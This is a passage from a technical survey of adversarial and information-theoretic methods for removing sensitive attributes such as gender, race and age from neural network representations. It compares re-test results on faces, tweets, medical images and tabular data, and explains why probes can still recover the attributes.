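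| Gender, trained on EB2, tested on EB1 | 0.578 | 0.573 | 0.642 |
| Age, trained on EB1, tested on EB2 | 0.543 | 0.668 | 0.653 |
| Age, trained on EB2, tested on EB1 | 0.489 | 0.642 | 0.622 |

BlindEye did better on both age tests, and 68% accuracy on gender is still poor when guessing gives about 50%. On a mixed test set with all four groups, Learning Not to Learn did better than BlindEye on both tasks, but it improved on ordinary training by only 0.3 to 4.8 percentage points. EB1 has more than twice as many images as EB2, so a random sample of the same photographs would contain mostly young women and older men. A network trained on EB1 can therefore do fairly well on the mixed set while still relying on age.

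Kim and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to a real link between age and gender. A digit's colour is unrelated to its shape, so a network can ignore colour without losing useful information. But some features, such as a beard, are evidence of both age and gender, so removing information about one can damage information about the other. They conclude that developers need to understand a bias well before they remove it.

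The training sets also limit what the penalty can remove. The label head computes its prediction Ŷ from Z alone, so Z must contain at least as much information about S as the predictions do, or I(S;Z) ≥ I(S;Ŷ). In EB1 every woman is young and every man is older, so correct gender predictions for the training faces also identify everyone's age group. The penalty therefore cannot reach zero unless the network stops predicting gender. The penalty can only discourage other information about age, such as whether a woman is 19 or 29.

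All these scores measure accuracy at the main task on images where the planted link is absent or reversed. Kim and colleagues write that the adversary fails at the end of training because the encoder has unlearned the attribute, but they did not check this by training a new probe on the finished representations. Better accuracy shows that the network relies less on S, but a network can rely on an attribute much less and still encode almost as much about it, as the chest X-ray models in the previous section did.

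Alvi and colleagues reported how well classifiers predicted the unwanted attributes after training. For a network that recognises age, accuracy at predicting gender fell from 99% to 56% (chance is 50%). For one that recognises head pose, accuracy at predicting ancestral origin fell from 88% to 39% (chance is 25%). These seem to be the scores of the adversaries used in training, so a new probe might do better.

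BlindEye did much better in its own paper's test on actors' faces than in the later one. Removing age raised gender recognition accuracy from 70% to 86% after training on young women and older men, and from 62% to 82% after training on older women and young men. That paper's test set had equal numbers of men and women in each age band, and it used a different network, already trained on faces. Either difference could explain part of the gap.

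### What the adversary sees

The fairness criterion an adversary enforces depends on the information it receives. Edwards and Storkey (2016), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, gave it every person's whole representation, Z. If even the best possible adversary can't predict the sensitive attribute from Z better than chance, Z has the same distribution in every group, a condition called marginal invariance. Demographic parity then holds for any classifier that uses only Z, as the first section explained. *Learning Not to Learn* gives its adversary the same information, so in principle it also aims at demographic parity.

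Beutel and colleagues kept the adversary there but trained it on different people. Using census data, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, with gender as S. An adversary that sees only high earners can penalise the encoder only for differences between male and female high earners. If the adversary fails completely, men and women with high incomes have the same chance of a correct prediction. This criterion, equality of opportunity, is half of equalized odds because it covers only one of the two outcomes. In the experiments, equality within each income group improved most when the adversary was trained on that group.

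Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, attached the adversary to the model's output instead. The criterion is demographic parity if the adversary receives only the prediction Ŷ, and equalized odds if it also receives the true outcome Y. With Y, the adversary can already use any link between Y and S, so the model is penalised only for what Ŷ adds. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), the adversary can be given Z and Y. If Z doesn't help it predict S once it has Y, then Z has the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. This is class-conditional invariance, and it gives equalized odds for every classifier that uses only Z.

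| What the adversary receives | Criterion if the best possible adversary fails | Which classifiers it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z, for everyone | Demographic parity | Any that use only Z |
| Z, for people with one outcome | Equality of opportunity | Any that use only Z |
| Z and Y | Equalized odds | Any that use only Z |
| Ŷ | Demographic parity | The trained model |
| Ŷ and Y | Equalized odds | The trained model |

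Madras and colleagues also proved a limit on the gap in approval rates when an adversary does better than random guessing. They score the adversary by adding the share of each group that it identifies correctly and subtracting 1, so random guessing scores 0 and identifying everyone correctly scores 1. The lender in the first section approved 50% of group A and 20% of group B. An adversary that guesses A for every approval and B for every refusal is right about 50% of A and 80% of B, so it scores 0.5 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.3, which equals the gap in approval rates. Any classifier's decisions can serve as guesses in this way, so if the best adversary scores 0.05, no classifier that uses Z can have a gap above five percentage points.

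This score gives each group equal weight, which matters when one group is small. In an example from the same paper, the first group makes up 95% of people, and 3% of the first group and 40% of the second have a yes/no feature. Even among people with the feature, most belong to the first group. An adversary that minimises the ordinary cross-entropy and guesses the likelier group therefore guesses the first group for everyone, so its guesses don't differ between the groups. With equal weights, the best adversary uses the feature and scores 0.37. Similarly, in experiments by Beutel and colleagues, an adversary trained on equal numbers of men and women made the results fairer and more stable, though less accurate, than one trained on the original mix. As few as 500 people with known gender, 1.5% of the training data, were usually enough for a clear effect.

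Training for one fairness criterion can worsen results on another. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) scored versions of the Madras method on several criteria. The version trained for demographic parity left a gap of 0.03 on demographic parity but 0.24 on equalized odds. The version trained for equalized odds left a gap of 0.13 on demographic parity and 0.07 on equalized odds.

An adversary on the output protects only the decisions it was trained on. Madras and colleagues showed this using the insurance records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (above or below 70) as S. They trained representations, froze them, and trained ordinary classifiers on them to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. Their method gave the fairest predictions for seven of the ten, and on average it reduced the gap in equalized odds by about 20% compared with a classifier trained on the raw data.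 Representations from an output-only adversary did about as well as those from a network with a simple fairness penalty.

They also trained a new probe to predict age group. It was right for 78.7% of patients when it used ordinary representations, 78.6% or 78.7% with the output-only adversary, and 76.1% with their method. Always guessing the larger age group would be right for about 74%. Their method therefore removed more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing, while the output-only adversary removed almost none.

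### Why the adversary is never optimal

These guarantees depend on the best possible adversary. Ragonesi and colleagues object that adversarial training cannot use one, because if developers train the adversary to its optimum before every encoder update, its gradients become too small for the encoder to learn from. If the adversary's weight in the worked example above were 5 instead of 0.5, the adversary would assign S = 1 a probability of 99.995%, and the gradient on z would shrink from −0.134 to −0.0002. The encoder would then receive almost no signal when Z revealed the most about S.

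Edwards and Storkey had already called it "unrealistic" to expect an optimal adversary. They found that gradients are weak when the adversary is too good and uninformative when it is too poor. They usually alternated updates between the encoder and the adversary. They also tried pausing the adversary when its accuracy rose above 90% and pausing the encoder when that accuracy fell below 60%, which sometimes helped. Zhang and colleagues had similar trouble when they aimed for equalized odds. Their models often ended up closer to demographic parity until they gradually increased the adversary's influence during training.

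The objection applies to both terms that Learning Not to Learn uses against its adversary, since the gradient of the entropy term also vanishes when h is certain. It is weaker against BlindEye, although Ragonesi and colleagues criticize that method too. With two values of S, the gradient of BlindEye's confusion loss with respect to the number inside σ (0.5z in the worked example) is Q − 0.5, where Q is the adversary's probability that S = 1. In the worked example this is 0.231, so the gradient on z is half of that, 0.116. If the adversary's weight were 5 instead of 0.5, the gradient on z would grow to about 2.5 rather than vanish. BlindEye can therefore train its adversary fully before each encoder update and keep the gradient strong, but an encoder that confuses one adversary may still not confuse the next.

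Ragonesi and colleagues propose mutual information backpropagation, which replaces the adversary with a network T that estimates the mutual information. T gives a score to each pair of a representation and an attribute value. Some pairs are real, and others combine the representation of one image with the attribute of another. The estimate is

Î(Z;S) = max over T of { E_real[T(z,s)] − log E_shuffled[exp T(z,s)] }.

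If Z and S are independent, real and shuffled pairs have the same distribution and the estimate is zero. The encoder changes its weights to reduce the estimate. Gradients do not fade as T improves, so T can train for many steps before each encoder update (80 in the digit experiment). The method is still adversarial in form, because the encoder minimises the estimate that T maximises. The estimate is only a lower bound, so if T is too weak, it can be near zero even when Z still contains plenty of information about S.

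On the coloured digits, this method reached 86% in the hardest setting and 98% in the easiest, compared with 82% and 96% for Learning Not to Learn. On faces the two were about equal; for example, both scored 68% when networks learned gender from EB1 and were tested on EB2. However, Ragonesi and colleagues used only 2,000 training faces, because ordinary training on the full sets gave much better results than Kim and colleagues had published for ordinary training. Part of the benefit reported for these methods may therefore reflect a weak baseline.

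### Re-tests on shared benchmarks

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, compared seven methods with ordinary training. On each dataset, every method used the same architecture and the same procedure for choosing settings. They averaged accuracy over groups, weighting small and large groups equally. Learning Not to Learn scored below ordinary training on all three datasets.

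| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | Learning Not to Learn | Best method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CelebA: is this celebrity's hair blond? | 80.3% | 79.2% | 88.6% |
| Biased MNIST: digits with seven planted biases | 42.0% | 40.6% | 56.6% |
| GQA: questions about photographs | 44.8% | 28.6% | 46.9% |

The small difference on CelebA may be chance, because each method had only one training run there. But CelebA should have suited the adversarial method, because it has a single labelled attribute, gender, and a rare group, blond men, who make up 0.86% of the training images. Simply giving rare groups more weight raised accuracy to 87.4%.

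Biased MNIST is harder than the original coloured digits. Background colour, texture, position and four other features each match the digit in 70% of the training images. In the main comparison, the researchers labelled one of these features at a time, so the method was not trained to ignore the other six. Its accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training, and remained lower when they labelled all seven, so the missing labels do not fully explain the result. The method also relied on labelled features about as much as on unlabelled ones.

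On GQA, Learning Not to Learn scored 42.9% when the researchers divided the data into two groups, common and rare answers, but only 10.7% when they used 133,328 groups. An adversary can hardly learn to predict an attribute with so many values, many of them rare, so its gradients are little help in training the encoder.

Zong, Yang and Hospedales (2022), in *MEDFAIR*, moved the comparison to medical images. They trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, including chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans, with age, sex, race or skin type as S. They ranked eleven algorithms, including Learning Not to Learn and the method of Madras and colleagues, by overall diagnostic AUROC, AUROC in the worst-off group and the gap between groups. No algorithm did significantly better than ordinary training on any of these measures, on the original data or on data from other sources.

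That result does not prove that all the algorithms are equally good, because the test compares average ranks and some datasets had only a few hundred scans, so it could miss a modest advantage. SWAD, which ranked best for overall and worst-group performance, does not use the sensitive attribute. It looks for network weights that still work well when changed slightly. Zong and colleagues suggest that such general methods have an advantage because real medical data combine several problems, such as wrong labels, small groups and different imaging protocols, while a method like disentanglement or resampling targets only one. They also found that ordinary training did significantly better for the worst-off group if developers considered that group's performance when choosing which trained model to keep.

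## Tweets: a new classifier recovers what the adversary missed

An encoder can retain the sensitive attribute S even when the adversary can no longer predict it. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) tested for this by training a new classifier on the finished representations of tweets. The classifier had the same architecture as the adversary and learned from the same tweets, yet it predicted the writers' race, gender and age better than chance.

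### Race, gender and age from short messages

Elazar and Goldberg used two collections of tweets. The first came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Its race labels were estimated from each author's location and words, and they actually distinguish African-American English from Standard American English, which the researchers used as stand-ins for Black and White authors. The second collection had up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 people. Annotators had worked out each person's gender and age group (18–34, or 35 and over) partly from LinkedIn profiles. Each collection supplied at least 160,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing.

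Each network learned one of two tasks. In the sentiment task, it predicted whether a tweet had contained positive or negative emojis. In the mention task, it predicted whether the tweet had named another user. The researchers had deleted the emojis and names beforehand. For each answer, half of the tweets came from each group, so S did not help predict Y, and a random guess of S was right 50% of the time.

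If no probe could beat 50%, any decisions based on Z would satisfy demographic parity. They would not necessarily satisfy equalized odds, even in balanced data, though Elazar and Goldberg argue that they would. A representation could record the true sentiment for one group and the result of a coin toss for the other. It would be positive for half of each group, so it would reveal nothing about S, but predictions based on it would be perfect for one group and no better than chance for the other.

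The encoder was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), which processes a tweet word by word and outputs a list of 300 numbers, Z. The label head and the adversary were small networks with one hidden layer. The researchers used gradient reversal to train the encoder against the adversary, then froze the encoder and trained the probe.

| Task and attribute | Probe's accuracy, ordinary training | Probe's accuracy, adversarial training | Adversary's distance from 50% |
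| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 1.0 points |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 3.9 points |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 0.5 points |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 0.4 points |

Adversarial training cut the probe's advantage over guessing by 59% for race in the sentiment task, but by only 16% for gender. Accuracy at the main task fell by two or three percentage points in three of the four cases. Judged by the adversary's score alone, training would have looked most successful for gender and age, where it removed the least.

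Overfitting alone does not seem to explain the leakage. If the encoder and adversary had removed the sensitive attribute only from the representations of the tweets they trained on, a probe trained and tested on those same tweets should have scored about 50%, but the probes scored between 58% and 64%. Elazar and Goldberg also tried 166,000 further tweets that they had not used in adversarial training. On these, the probe identified race from the sentiment representations with 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.0% on the original test tweets.

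To see what had leaked, they repeated the race experiment ten times and looked for tweets that at least nine of the ten probes classified correctly. Many contained spellings such as "Naw" and "Bestfrand" or constructions such as "Going over Bae house". The words in these tweets were rarer in the training data than the words in tweets that divided the probes evenly. The vectors for rare words receive few updates during training, which may be too few for the adversary to clean them. This can only be part of the explanation, because most of the leakage came from the LSTM rather than the word vectors. The probe scored 59.3% on a cleaned LSTM with uncleaned word vectors and 67.8% on an uncleaned LSTM with cleaned word vectors.

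### Why an adversary at chance proves little

Each update trains the encoder only to keep the current adversary from predicting S. Other classifiers may still be able to recover S, and so may the same adversary after more training.

Suppose one coordinate of Z is +1 for everyone in group A and −1 for everyone in group B. The adversary learns that a positive number means A. The encoder then swaps the signs, so the adversary misclassifies everyone. Once the adversary has learned the new rule, the encoder swaps the signs back.

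| Stage | Coordinate for A / B | Adversary's rule | Adversary's accuracy | New probe's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 / −1 | Positive means A | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | −1 / +1 | Positive means A | 0% | 100% |
| 3 | −1 / +1 | Negative means A | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | +1 / −1 | Negative means A | 0% | 100% |

The adversary averages 50% accuracy over the four stages, but the coordinate identifies the group perfectly at every stage. A new probe can recover the group because the encoder is frozen and can't swap the signs again.

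Gradient reversal can produce such a cycle by itself. Let the coordinate z be c for group A and −c for group B, and let the adversary give group A a probability of σ(wz). Its loss is then −ln σ(wc) for everybody. With a step size of η, one simultaneous update changes the two numbers by

Δw = η·c·σ(−wc) and Δc = −η·w·σ(−wc).

It follows that w·Δw + c·Δc = 0. If the steps are very small, w² + c² stays constant and the point (w, c) moves around a circle. The representation hides the group only when c = 0, which happens momentarily, twice per lap. Larger steps make the point spiral outwards.

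*Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar oscillation in adversarial training with swapped labels. Once the encoder reaches its optimum, the adversary can flip the sign of its prediction. The paper presents the confusion loss, which BlindEye also uses, as the alternative. In the example above, that loss would push c towards zero instead of past it.

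Sign-flipping also happens with real text. In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) tried a loss that penalised the encoder whenever the adversary gave the correct group a high probability. With only two groups, the encoder learned to make the adversary choose the wrong one, and a probe could still recover S.

Nobody has shown that this is what happened in Elazar and Goldberg's experiment. Their adversary's accuracy fluctuated around 50% rather than swinging between 0% and 100%. But an encoder with 300 coordinates can rearrange different traces of S at different times, which could keep the adversary near chance without those swings.

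### Larger, heavier and multiple adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways. They enlarged its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, gave its loss up to five times as much weight, and trained the encoder against several adversaries with different random starting weights. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues later tried a different method, Adversarial Scrubber, which uses BERT, a larger pretrained language model, as the encoder. It adds a small network, the scrubber, that processes BERT's output before the other classifiers receive it. On tweets, training rewards BERT and the scrubber for making the adversary's predictions uncertain, much like the entropy term in *Learning Not to Learn*.

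| Probe's accuracy | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LSTM, ordinary training | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| LSTM, standard adversary | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| LSTM, best larger adversary | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| LSTM, best heavier adversary | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| LSTM, five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |
| BERT, ordinary training | 81.2% | 68.5% | 60.1% |
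| BERT, Adversarial Scrubber | 58.2% | 50.8% | 54.7% |

No single setting in the LSTM experiments worked best for all three attributes. A size of 8,000 units worked best for hiding gender and 500 for hiding age, while no increase in size helped with race. The table also slightly overstates how well these methods work, because it shows the best of several settings on the same test tweets.

Stronger adversarial pressure made training unstable. When the adversarial loss was weighted five times as heavily as usual, the sentiment classifier never did better than guessing, and with ten adversaries the model could not learn the main task. Neither combining the three methods nor periodically resetting the adversary's weights improved the results further.

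Real data are rarely balanced, so Elazar and Goldberg also built a version of the dataset in which one group wrote most of the positive tweets and the other most of the negative ones. They still trained and tested the probe on balanced data, so that it couldn't score well by predicting sentiment. The probe identified race with 73.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 60.6% after training with the standard adversary. Every larger or more heavily weighted adversary that allowed the main task to train did worse, with probe accuracy between 62% and 69%. Training with five adversaries lowered the probe's accuracy to 58.6%.

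Adversarial Scrubber almost eliminated the gender leakage without reducing performance on the mention task. It also removed most of the race leakage, but sentiment accuracy fell from 76.4% to 72.9% and the probe remained 8.2 points above chance. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues prove that their method leaks nothing under certain conditions, including an optimal adversary, which is hard to obtain in practice.

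A company would also lose much of the protection if it stored BERT's output from before the scrubber instead of the scrubber's output. A classifier could predict race from BERT's output with an F1 score of 69.7, compared with 58.2 from the scrubber's. (F1 combines how many members of a group a classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that group, and random guessing here gives 50.)

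### Do the probes work on new authors?

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, questioned what the probes for gender and age had learned. A probe uses any correlation it finds, including those that occur by chance in a particular sample. With tweets from only 436 authors, it might learn that tweets about a certain football club come from men over 35 because one such man tweets about it constantly.

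Barrett and colleagues therefore set aside 10,000 tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. They also tested the probes on text from other sources, without retraining them.

| Test text, after adversarial training | Probe's accuracy, gender | Probe's accuracy, age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same collection, new authors | 53.7% | 53.5% |
| New tweets by 100 authors | 52.6% | not tested |
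| Another Twitter collection | 50.7% | not tested |
| Blogs | 50.0% | 55.1% |
| Hotel reviews | 49.3% | 50.3% |
| Other social media | 48.3% | 50.2% |

They conclude that the leakage was specific to the original sample and would not bias the model's decisions on new samples. Probes on representations trained without an adversary transferred just as badly, so the adversary does not explain the poor transfer. For age, such a probe scored 67.9% on new authors from the same collection but only 50% to 51% on blogs, reviews and other social media.

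This seriously weakens the evidence on gender and age but doesn't eliminate it, because the scores on new authors from the same collection were significantly above chance, as was the score for age on blogs. Barrett and colleagues did not test race, the attribute behind the 59.7% on unseen tweets. The race corpus has millions of users, so the habits of a few people are a less likely explanation there. But those unseen tweets came from the same corpus, whose race labels depend partly on the words. The 59.7% is good evidence that the encoder still recorded dialect, but it doesn't show how well the probe would identify race in other text.

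The two tests also measure different things. Barrett and colleagues tested whether an existing probe works on new text. A recipient who has new text and some labels for it can train a new probe, which may succeed where the old one failed. To check whether representations are safe to share, developers would need to train a probe on the new population and test it on authors who were not in its training data.

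### Probes that pick up the task as well

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that probes are also a poor guide for removing S. If S is correlated with the task, a probe for S tends to use task features too, just as a probe for race can pick up signs of disease in X-rays. Removing everything the probe uses would therefore hurt performance on the main task.

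Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe can use task features even if the features of S are sufficient by themselves. As an example, suppose Z has one coordinate for profession and one for gender:

| | Profession | Gender | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most women | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Other women | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Most men | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Other men | 1 | −3 | −2 |

A probe could classify everyone correctly from the gender coordinate alone, with the closest people 1 unit from the boundary. A probe that uses the sum of the two coordinates also classifies everyone correctly, with everyone 2/√2 ≈ 1.41 units from the boundary. Many training methods favour a wider margin, so they would produce the probe that uses the sum.

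If developers delete the direction that this probe uses, by subtracting half the sum of the two coordinates from each, most women and most men end up at (0, 0), so their profession is lost. The other women move to (−2, 2) and the other men to (2, −2), so their gender is still obvious. Some forms of linear erasure, covered in a later section, repeat a step like this many times. Kumar and colleagues applied one to tweet classifiers that had not relied on race or gender. When S and Y were correlated, accuracy at the main task eventually fell below 60%.

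Adversarial training has a related problem. The adversary can be equally accurate on two encoders even though only one of them has removed S. If the features of S widen the margin on the main task, training will select the encoder that keeps them. The proofs assume a frozen encoder with simple linear layers on top, but Kumar and colleagues also ran experiments without those restrictions, on tweets from the same two collections. They measured a classifier's reliance on S by its accuracy for people who break the correlation, such as those who write positive tweets in the group that mostly writes negative ones. Adversarial training did not significantly reduce this reliance compared with ordinary training.

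Adversarial training could even increase a classifier's reliance on the feature it was meant to remove. In a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, a classifier that initially made little use of negation words such as "never" relied on them more after being trained adversarially to ignore them.

### Recent tests on genes and hospital notes

Newer studies have found the same gap between adversary and probe in other kinds of data. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice, the outcome Y, from gene activity. The attributes to remove were sex, tissue, measuring platform and the study each sample came from.

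In each training step, the researchers updated the adversary five times and the encoder twice against it, to keep the adversary strong. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, still recovered considerable information about the attributes from the finished representations, even though the adversary's loss had risen and then levelled off, an apparent sign of success. The classifier's accuracy usually fell as the researchers gave the adversary more weight, but not always. The adversary was a much larger, non-linear network, so a lack of capacity can't explain its failure. Paul and colleagues suggest that complete removal may be impossible when an attribute is correlated with age.

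Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) had more success in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, but only in one part of the model. They used gradient reversal on a Llama-3.1-8B language model that summarises hospital notes. They applied the adversary to the vector for the last piece of the input text, a vector that a hospital might store for later searches. Their test set had equal numbers of patients from five racial categories, so guessing gives 20% accuracy. A linear probe identified race from this vector with 23.0% accuracy after ordinary training and 20.3% after adversarial training, with little loss in summary quality.

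Developers often store the average of a text's vectors instead. Probes on these averages still scored between 27% and 33% in the adversarially trained model. When the adversary was trained directly against the average, a linear probe scored 30.8% even on the version with the least leakage.

The result for the last vector was also fragile. A probe with a hidden layer scored 20.6% after 1,200 training steps and 22.8% after 2,000, although the confidence intervals for these two scores overlap. The later score was about the same as with ordinary training. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend saving several versions of the model during training and choosing between them with a new probe on separate validation data.

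## Eight methods tested by automated search on tabular data

Elazar and Goldberg chose their probes by hand, and a probe of the wrong kind can miss information that another would find. Cerrato and colleagues instead used automated machine learning (AutoML) to look for S in the representations from eight methods. AutoML software chooses the probe by trying many kinds of classifier, settings and ways of preparing the data.

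Their six datasets are tables with one row per person. S is gender in the census dataset Adult and in German credit records, age in a bank's marketing records, and ethnicity in COMPAS, a dataset about people arrested in the United States. The other two are census records from Alaska and Hawaii, with race as S. The researchers picked those states because AutoML predicted race there much better than linear models did, so they expected race to be hard to remove.

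Every method minimises a weighted sum, (1 − γ) × task loss + γ × fairness loss, so γ = 0 ignores S and γ = 1 ignores the task. For each method and dataset, the researchers repeated four steps 15 times:

1. They put a random two thirds of the people in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. With γ = 0, they tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that predicted Y best.
3. They retrained the model from scratch at 11 values of γ from 0 to 1.
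4. For each value, they took Z from the second-to-last layer, had AutoML search for a probe on the training set, and scored that probe on the test set.

Step 2 fits each combination three times, which comes to 216,000 fits over the 720 repetitions. Step 3 added 7,920, for a total of about 225,000. AutoML required another 110,000, about 14 for each set of representations.

| Method | How it tries to remove S | Encoder's output | Probe at high γ |
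| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial classifier | Gradient reversal | Precise numbers | Often well above chance |
| Prototypes (2013) | Equal average weights in each group | Precise numbers | Often well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Penalty on differences between the groups' distributions | Precise numbers | Often well above chance |
| NVP | Gathers S in one coordinate and sets it to zero | Precise numbers | Often well above chance |
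| Variational fair autoencoder | Penalty on differences between distributions, and noise | Random numbers | Near chance |
| ICVAE | Penalty on estimated mutual information, and noise | Random numbers | Near chance |
| BinaryMI | Penalty on mutual information | Random bits | Near chance |
| DetBinaryMI | As BinaryMI, without the randomness | Rounded bits | Near chance |

The first four methods are deterministic, so the same person always receives the same Z. DetBinaryMI is also deterministic, but it rounds its output so coarsely that information about S can disappear.

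This split was not visible in the models' decisions. On most datasets, the methods achieved about the same balance between accuracy and demographic parity. On COMPAS, the adversarial classifier achieved the best balance, but AutoML could still predict ethnicity from its representations.

Step 2 weakens the comparison because it selects settings for accuracy alone. An adversary that needs careful balancing might do better with settings chosen for removing the sensitive attribute. The successful methods were generally less accurate than the deterministic models and varied more between repetitions.

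### What a one-to-one mapping preserves

Cerrato and colleagues explain the split with a theorem. If an encoder never gives two different inputs the same representation, then I(Z;S) = I(X;S), so Z contains exactly as much information about S as the original data. To prove it, they write the mutual information as

I(X;S) = H(X) + H(S) − H(X,S).

A one-to-one mapping relabels the values of X without changing their probabilities, so H(X) equals H(Z), H(X,S) equals H(Z,S), and the total stays the same. Someone who knew the encoder could reverse it to reconstruct X, then predict S from X.

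The theorem requires a one-to-one activation function (the function each unit applies to its weighted sum), such as tanh or the sigmoid σ. But that isn't enough, because the weights can also map different inputs to the same output. Cerrato and colleagues state that the result holds even when a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, but this is false in general. Suppose X consists of S and an unrelated feature, and a layer with one output gives S a weight of 0. If S is split evenly between two values, the layer reduces the information about S from one bit to zero.

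A weaker version does hold for data with finitely many distinct rows. If two yes/no features have weights of 1 and 1, the possible sums are 0, 1, 1 and 2, so two different rows get the same sum. With weights of 1 and 0.7, the sums are 0, 0.7, 1 and 1.7, so all four rows stay distinct. Almost any choice of weights keeps the rows distinct, and training is unlikely to reach an exception by accident. With continuous features, a narrower layer can lose information even when the weights are not one of these exceptions.

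The theorem also does not apply to ReLU units, which replace every negative weighted sum with zero and so give everyone with a negative sum the same value. With discrete data, however, I(Z;S) changes only in jumps as the weights change. Its gradient is zero between jumps, so gradient descent cannot use it to adjust the weights. When Cerrato and colleagues gave the adversarial classifier ReLU units, AutoML could still predict S, and γ made little difference.

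Rounding also merges values. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in neural networks, a sigmoid returns exactly 1 for any input above about 17, so inputs of 20 and 30 give the same output. NVP by design maps different people to the same representation when it sets a coordinate to zero, yet its representations still leaked the sensitive attribute. The theorem therefore explains one way removal can fail, but not every failure in the table.

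### Information that a classifier can extract

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard S is to predict in practice. If every person in a dataset has a unique row X, then X contains all the information about S within that dataset, because a lookup table could return each person's S. The table would be useless for a new person. AutoML's scores are more informative because they are computed on people who weren't in the probe's training data.

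The theorem also implies that γ cannot affect the information in a one-to-one representation, though it can affect how easily a probe can extract it. Suppose a coordinate is 0.001 for women and −0.001 for men. It identifies everyone's sex, but a probe needs a very large weight to use it, and training may stop long before the weight grows that large.

Gupta, Ferber and colleagues (2021), in *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation*, found this kind of concealment in two adversarial methods on the Adult data. A new classifier with the adversary's architecture could not predict gender from the representations. After they rescaled each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a routine step before training, the same kind of classifier predicted gender easily. For two groups of equal size, this rescaling would turn values of ±0.001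 into ±1. Building a similar rescaling into the adversary during training hardly changed the result.

### Noise and merged cells

Giving people the same representation Z removes information if those people have different values of S. Suppose an encoder sorts 100 women and 100 men into four cells and gives everyone in a cell the same Z.

| Cell | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 40 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 40 |
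| C | 30 | 20 |
| D | 20 | 30 |

Guessing the more common sex in each cell is right for 140 of the 200 people, or 70%. If the encoder merges A with B and C with D, both new cells contain 50 women and 50 men, and no classifier can beat 50%. The information about sex falls from 0.15 bits to zero. The merger loses no information about repayment if people in A and B repay loans equally often, and likewise in C and D. But if people in A repay and people in B default, a lender can no longer tell them apart.

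Noise has a similar effect without fixed cells. Suppose the encoder computes a mean of 0.1 for every woman and −0.1 for every man, then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best guess of a person's sex from the noisy result is right only 54% of the time, whereas a guess from the mean would always be right. The noise must be drawn only once for each person, because a recipient who could average 1,000 fresh draws for the same person would be right 99.9% of the time.

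The variational fair autoencoder, which Christos Louizos and others introduced in 2016, combines noise with two further measures. An autoencoder compresses X into Z, and a second network, the decoder, reconstructs X from Z. Here the decoder also receives S, so Z can leave S out without making the reconstruction worse. Apart from any term for predicting Y, training maximises

E[log p(X|Z,S)] − KL(q(Z|X,S) ‖ N(0,1)) − β·MMD.

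The first term rewards good reconstructions. The second compares q, each person's distribution of Z, with a standard normal distribution in every coordinate. This stops the encoder from making the means so large that the noise has little effect. With a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 0.005 for a mean of 0.1 and 5,000 for a mean of 100.

MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, penalises differences between the groups' distributions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the first section's prototype example, the weights were all 0.5 for women and either 0.1 or 0.9 for men. Their averages were equal, but the averages of their squares were 0.25 for women and 0.41 for men. MMD compares the averages of many functions of the data, such as the square, and with a suitable set of functions it is zero only if the distributions match. Deep Domain Confusion uses the same penalty without the noise,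 and its representations leaked, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

*Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2022) introduced BinaryMI. Each unit in one layer computes a probability, then outputs 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. The method counts how often each pattern of bits occurs in each group and estimates I(Z;S) from the counts. With 20 units there are over a million possible patterns, too many to count reliably in most datasets.

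The same paper proposes a version that needs less computation. It adds up each unit's mutual information with S and treats the sum as an upper limit on the layer's mutual information with S, but the layer's actual value can be higher. For example, if two units output independent fair coin tosses and S is 1 exactly when they differ, each unit alone contains no information about S, but together they determine it.

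### Fair decisions from a leaky representation

Cerrato and colleagues suggest that decisions based on a representation that leaks S can still be fair because the classifier is weak. Suppose 50% of one group and 32% of another would repay a loan. A perfect classifier approves those shares, which leaves a gap of 18 percentage points. If coin tosses replace half of its decisions, the gap shrinks to 9 points although Z hasn't changed. Another recipient could train a better classifier on the same Z and widen the gap again.

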